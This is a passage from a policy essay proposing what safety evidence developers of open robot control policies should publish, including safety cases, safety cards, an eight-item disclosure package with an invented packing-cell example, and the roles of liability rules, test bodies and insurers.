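The American standard UL 4600 starts from the complete system instead of the component. It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) uses light road vehicles as its main example, but many of its long lists of prompts for them could apply to other autonomous machines. Car developers use UL 4600 because ISO 26262 is insufficient for highly automated vehicles that rely on machine learning, as *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains.

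By this definition, an open robot policy can't have its own safety case because it has no particular application. The packing cell can have one, and its integrator is the natural author. For example, the integrator might claim that the arm will not carry an exposed blade within reach of a packer, and support this with the choice of gripper, a rule about cutters and staged trials. The developer's records could support one step of the argument, such as the choice of which hazards to stage in the trials.

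However, UL 4600 is a poor model for what developers should publish. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, says that a developer need not make any of its safety case public. An independent assessor has to audit the case but need not come from outside the company. The assessor reports how far the developer conforms to the standard, not what the case contains. This works tolerably well when one company builds the vehicle and writes its safety case, but it would not help an outsider who downloads a model's weights.

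Developers can publish safety material, though. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Uber's self-driving division released its "Safety Case Framework" under a Creative Commons licence in July 2019. A framework outlines an argument, which is much less sensitive than a list of failures.

University of York guidance on autonomous systems includes a stage for operation outside the conditions that the designers defined, which robot developers should also address. The stage covers recognising the boundary of those conditions, crossing it, and limiting the risk beyond it. The developer of an open policy could state whether the software warns when a scene is unlike its training data. If it doesn't, the integrator needs another way to notice.

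### Safety cards and bills of materials

Chae and colleagues propose a template for a "safety card" to accompany open weights. It lists the model's ancestry, how the developer tuned its behaviour, observed failures, gaps in testing and a contact for safety concerns. Each card covers only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card, and should at least spot-check the main safety scenarios again.

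These parts would suit robots well, but the template's tests are mainly for chatbots. It covers jailbreaks, medical advice and child safety, but has no field for a collision or a dropped load. It also makes numerical results optional, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's ancestry more informative than benchmarks. For a robot policy, however, a count of dangerous grasps is more useful to an integrator than the name of the underlying language model.

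Software can fill in part of such a card automatically, but somebody still has to write down how the model fails. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated machine-readable inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The inventories included every model's name and version, a licence for 73% of models and training datasets for 39%. Fields drawn from the model card were only 19.5% complete on average, and just 211 models had a meaningful description.

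### Eight items

A package for open robot policies could combine the car industry's assumptions, the safety case's link between evidence and claims, and the safety card's notice to later developers.

| Item | Main users | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest of the executable policy, with hashes | Integrator, accident investigator | Is this the policy that the developer tested? |
| Robots and conditions tested | Integrator | Which results are relevant to this installation? |
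| Trial counts with harmful events and intervals | Integrator, insurer | Is this policy a better choice than another? |
| Failure catalogue | Integrator, operator | Which hazards need a design change or staged trials? |
| Assumptions about the safety layer | Integrator, robot maker | Which limits and stops must the installation have? |
| Changes that void the results | Integrator, operator | Does this change call for new trials? |
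| Regression tests to rerun | Integrator, anyone who fine-tunes | Has the changed policy become more dangerous? |
| Defect channel | Integrator, operator, developer | Should anyone stop the robot or change how they use it? |

If the manifest covers everything Tai recommends, software on the robot could refuse to start when a hash doesn't match, or at least show which setting differs.

Developers should report harmful events alongside trial counts because, as Fan and colleagues found, a high success rate can hide unsafe attempts. In *SafeStage* (2026), a test of four policies, 23.9% of all attempts completed the task while violating a safety requirement. Unlike an overall score, the benchmark also separates violations that occur before the robot moves the object, during transport and after placement. An integrator would respond differently to each, perhaps changing the gripper after a dangerous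 grasp or lowering the robot's speed after a dangerous swing.

An entry in the failure catalogue should describe the scene, the robot's movement, how often the failure occurred and in how many trials, preferably with a video. It should also say whether the developer has seen the failure in the released version or only in earlier ones. Failures seen only in earlier versions are worth listing because fine-tuning might bring them back.

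The assumptions about the safety layer are what the developer expects other equipment to prevent. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates safety authority and includes an "Action Proposal Contract". A developer that wants this kind of separation should state plainly that the policy only proposes movements and that something else must be able to block them.

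Developers should list which results each change would invalidate. For example, a new gripper invalidates the contact measurements but not the description of the training data.

For the regression tests, the developer can supply simulated scenes and instructions for building a few of them on a real table. Albertella and Sherwood suggest also testing systems with deliberately broken versions of the software. A robot developer could publish a recorded movement that swings the arm quickly towards a dummy hand. The integrator would play it with nobody nearby to check that the speed limit and the stop work even when the commands are bad.

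### The package for the packing cell

The developer of the packing cell's policy might fill in the package like this. All the figures are invented, and the upper bounds are one-sided at 95% confidence.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Manifest | Hashes of the weights and statistics file; 10 control steps a second; 8 actions before new pictures; 0 opens the gripper |
| Tested conditions | One six-axis arm, two-finger gripper, wrist and overhead cameras, household goods; nobody within reach |
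| Trials | 1,200 attempts, 31 of them stopped by an evaluator; 6 with a contact above 140 newtons (0.5%, upper bound 1.0%) |
| Failures | Picked up a kitchen knife in 3 of 60 trials with one on the table (5%, upper bound 12.4%) |
| Safety layer | The controller must enforce a speed limit and a stop; nobody should rely on the policy to avoid hands |
| Results void after | Fine-tuning, compression, or a change of gripper, camera position or control rate |
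| Regression tests | 40 simulated scenes with hands and blades, 5 scenes to build, 1 fast recorded movement |
| Defect channel | An email address and a public list of advisories, maintained for five years |

The knife entry matters most to the integrator. If the same 5% applied to cutters, and one box in 200 had a cutter among the goods, the arm would pick one up about once in 4,000 boxes, or once every two shifts. The integrator has fine-tuned the weights, so its own rate could be quite different, but the entry gives it a strong reason to deal with blades before running any trials.

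Adding "do not touch the cutter" to the instruction would probably work poorly, though it would be the easiest response. In *SafeStage*, prompts that described the specific hazard lowered both task success and safe success, and 73% of the successful attempts still violated the safety requirement. Using a wide suction gripper or having the boxes arrive open would work better, although the developer's contact measurements would no longer apply with a new gripper.

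Even with a complete package, the integrator must still show that:

- the cell runs the weights and settings that the integrator itself tested;
- the safety functions reach their performance level and stop the arm in time with the heaviest load it can pick up;
- the forces of contact stay within the limits wherever the arm could hit or trap someone;
- the fine-tuned policy behaves acceptably in staged trials with cutters and with hands in the box, which the developer never tested;
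- the arm stays still after a jam until someone resets it from outside the danger area;
- the warehouse company knows which changes require new trials.

### Asking more of some developers than others

A university group could fairly complain that eight items are too many for a model it published alongside a paper. If the group recommends no practical use for the model, a shorter version should be enough: the manifest, the tested conditions, any harmful events that its members recorded or remember, a statement that they did not look for others, and a contact address. Preparing this might take a day or two, mostly spent searching old logs.

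A company that promotes its policy for production use, or gives the weights away to sell chips or services, should publish all eight items and run trials that stage obvious hazards. If only explicit claims triggered this duty, a company selling chips or services could avoid it by keeping the model card vague while its sales staff talked about using the policy in factories. A university that recommends its policy for care homes should have the same duty even if it makes no money from the release, because it is inviting people to run the policy near frail residents.

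Anyone who fine-tunes a model and uploads the new version should give that version's hash, name the original model and say which of the original's test results no longer apply.

Chae and colleagues suggest that requirements could rise with training compute, benchmark performance or the scale of deployment. Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a robot control model is. SmolVLA has about a sixtieth as many parameters as Praxis-1, but a heavy robot arm controlled by either model could hit someone in the face.

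Another objection applies to mandatory disclosure in general. Chae and colleagues cite legal research showing that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that people who build on open models are more capable readers than ordinary consumers. This only partly answers the objection, because a ten-person integrator may read nothing beyond the installation commands. That is a reason to keep the disclosure package short and include automatic checks.

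### Disclosure and lawsuits

A company lawyer might object that the knife entry would help the injured packer in court, because it shows that the developer knew about the behaviour and released the weights anyway. A developer that kept no count would have less to explain.

Withholding safety results is legally riskier for developers than it seems, given the European disclosure rules and the value of a clear warning as a defence in the United States. But developers still have an incentive not to run the knife trials at all, because a court can't order a company to hand over results that don't exist.

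Legislators could reduce this temptation by barring claimants from using a published failure catalogue as proof of a defect, while leaving the underlying logs available to them. American federal courts already apply a comparable rule, under which an injured person generally can't use a manufacturer's later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. Protecting catalogues this way would take convenient evidence away from people who are hurt. The protection still seems worthwhile if it gets developers to publish failures before anyone is injured, but nobody has tried it for robot policies.

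### Why voluntary publication may not be enough

If one developer reports three knife grasps in 60 trials and its competitor reports nothing, a hurried buyer may well choose the competitor. The more honest developer then loses business because it tested its model and published the result. This is the best reason to require publication rather than recommend it, because buyers can compare results fairly only when every commercial developer has to publish them.

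A law would not reach every developer, and anonymous uploaders would probably ignore it. It could still require integrators who sell robot cells in a given country to obtain the package for any commercially supplied policy or do more testing themselves, which would give foreign developers a reason to provide one. Repositories such as Hugging Face could also refuse to label a robot policy as suitable for production until its developer had filled in the main fields.

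There is little evidence that such rules prevent harm. Chae and colleagues list the effect of their framework as an open question, and nobody has tested an evidence package on robot integrators. It would therefore make sense to start with commercial developers and the cheaper items: the manifest, trial counts, known failures and defect channel. Legislators could add staged hazard trials once developers and integrators agree on a few standard scenes.

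### Test bodies and insurers

An independent test body could run every policy through the same scenes and keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. This would deal with selective reporting better than any form that developers fill in. But the test body would not know what was in the training data unless the developer told it, and its results would be for the released weights, which most integrators then change. Test bodies also usually work for the companies whose products they assess. Projects like *RoboColosseum* could make a cheaper start by recording harmful events separately from other failures.

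Even without a new law, insurers that cover integrators or warehouse companies can ask for documents before they agree to a policy, and charge more when the documents are missing. A precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of electrical testing for fire insurers in the 1890s.

Insurers lack claims data. Suppose one covers 200 cells that run openly released control policies and sees no serious injuries in a year. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5% per cell a year. At €200,000 per injury, the expected annual cost per cell could be anywhere from nothing to €3,000, which is too wide a range for the insurer to tell a careful integrator from a careless one. The insurer would have to judge integrators by their safety evidence instead, and much of the evidence about the control policy has to come from its developer. A chip maker that wants its customers to get affordable cover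 would have a reason to supply that evidence, but a university whose researchers have moved on to another project would not.
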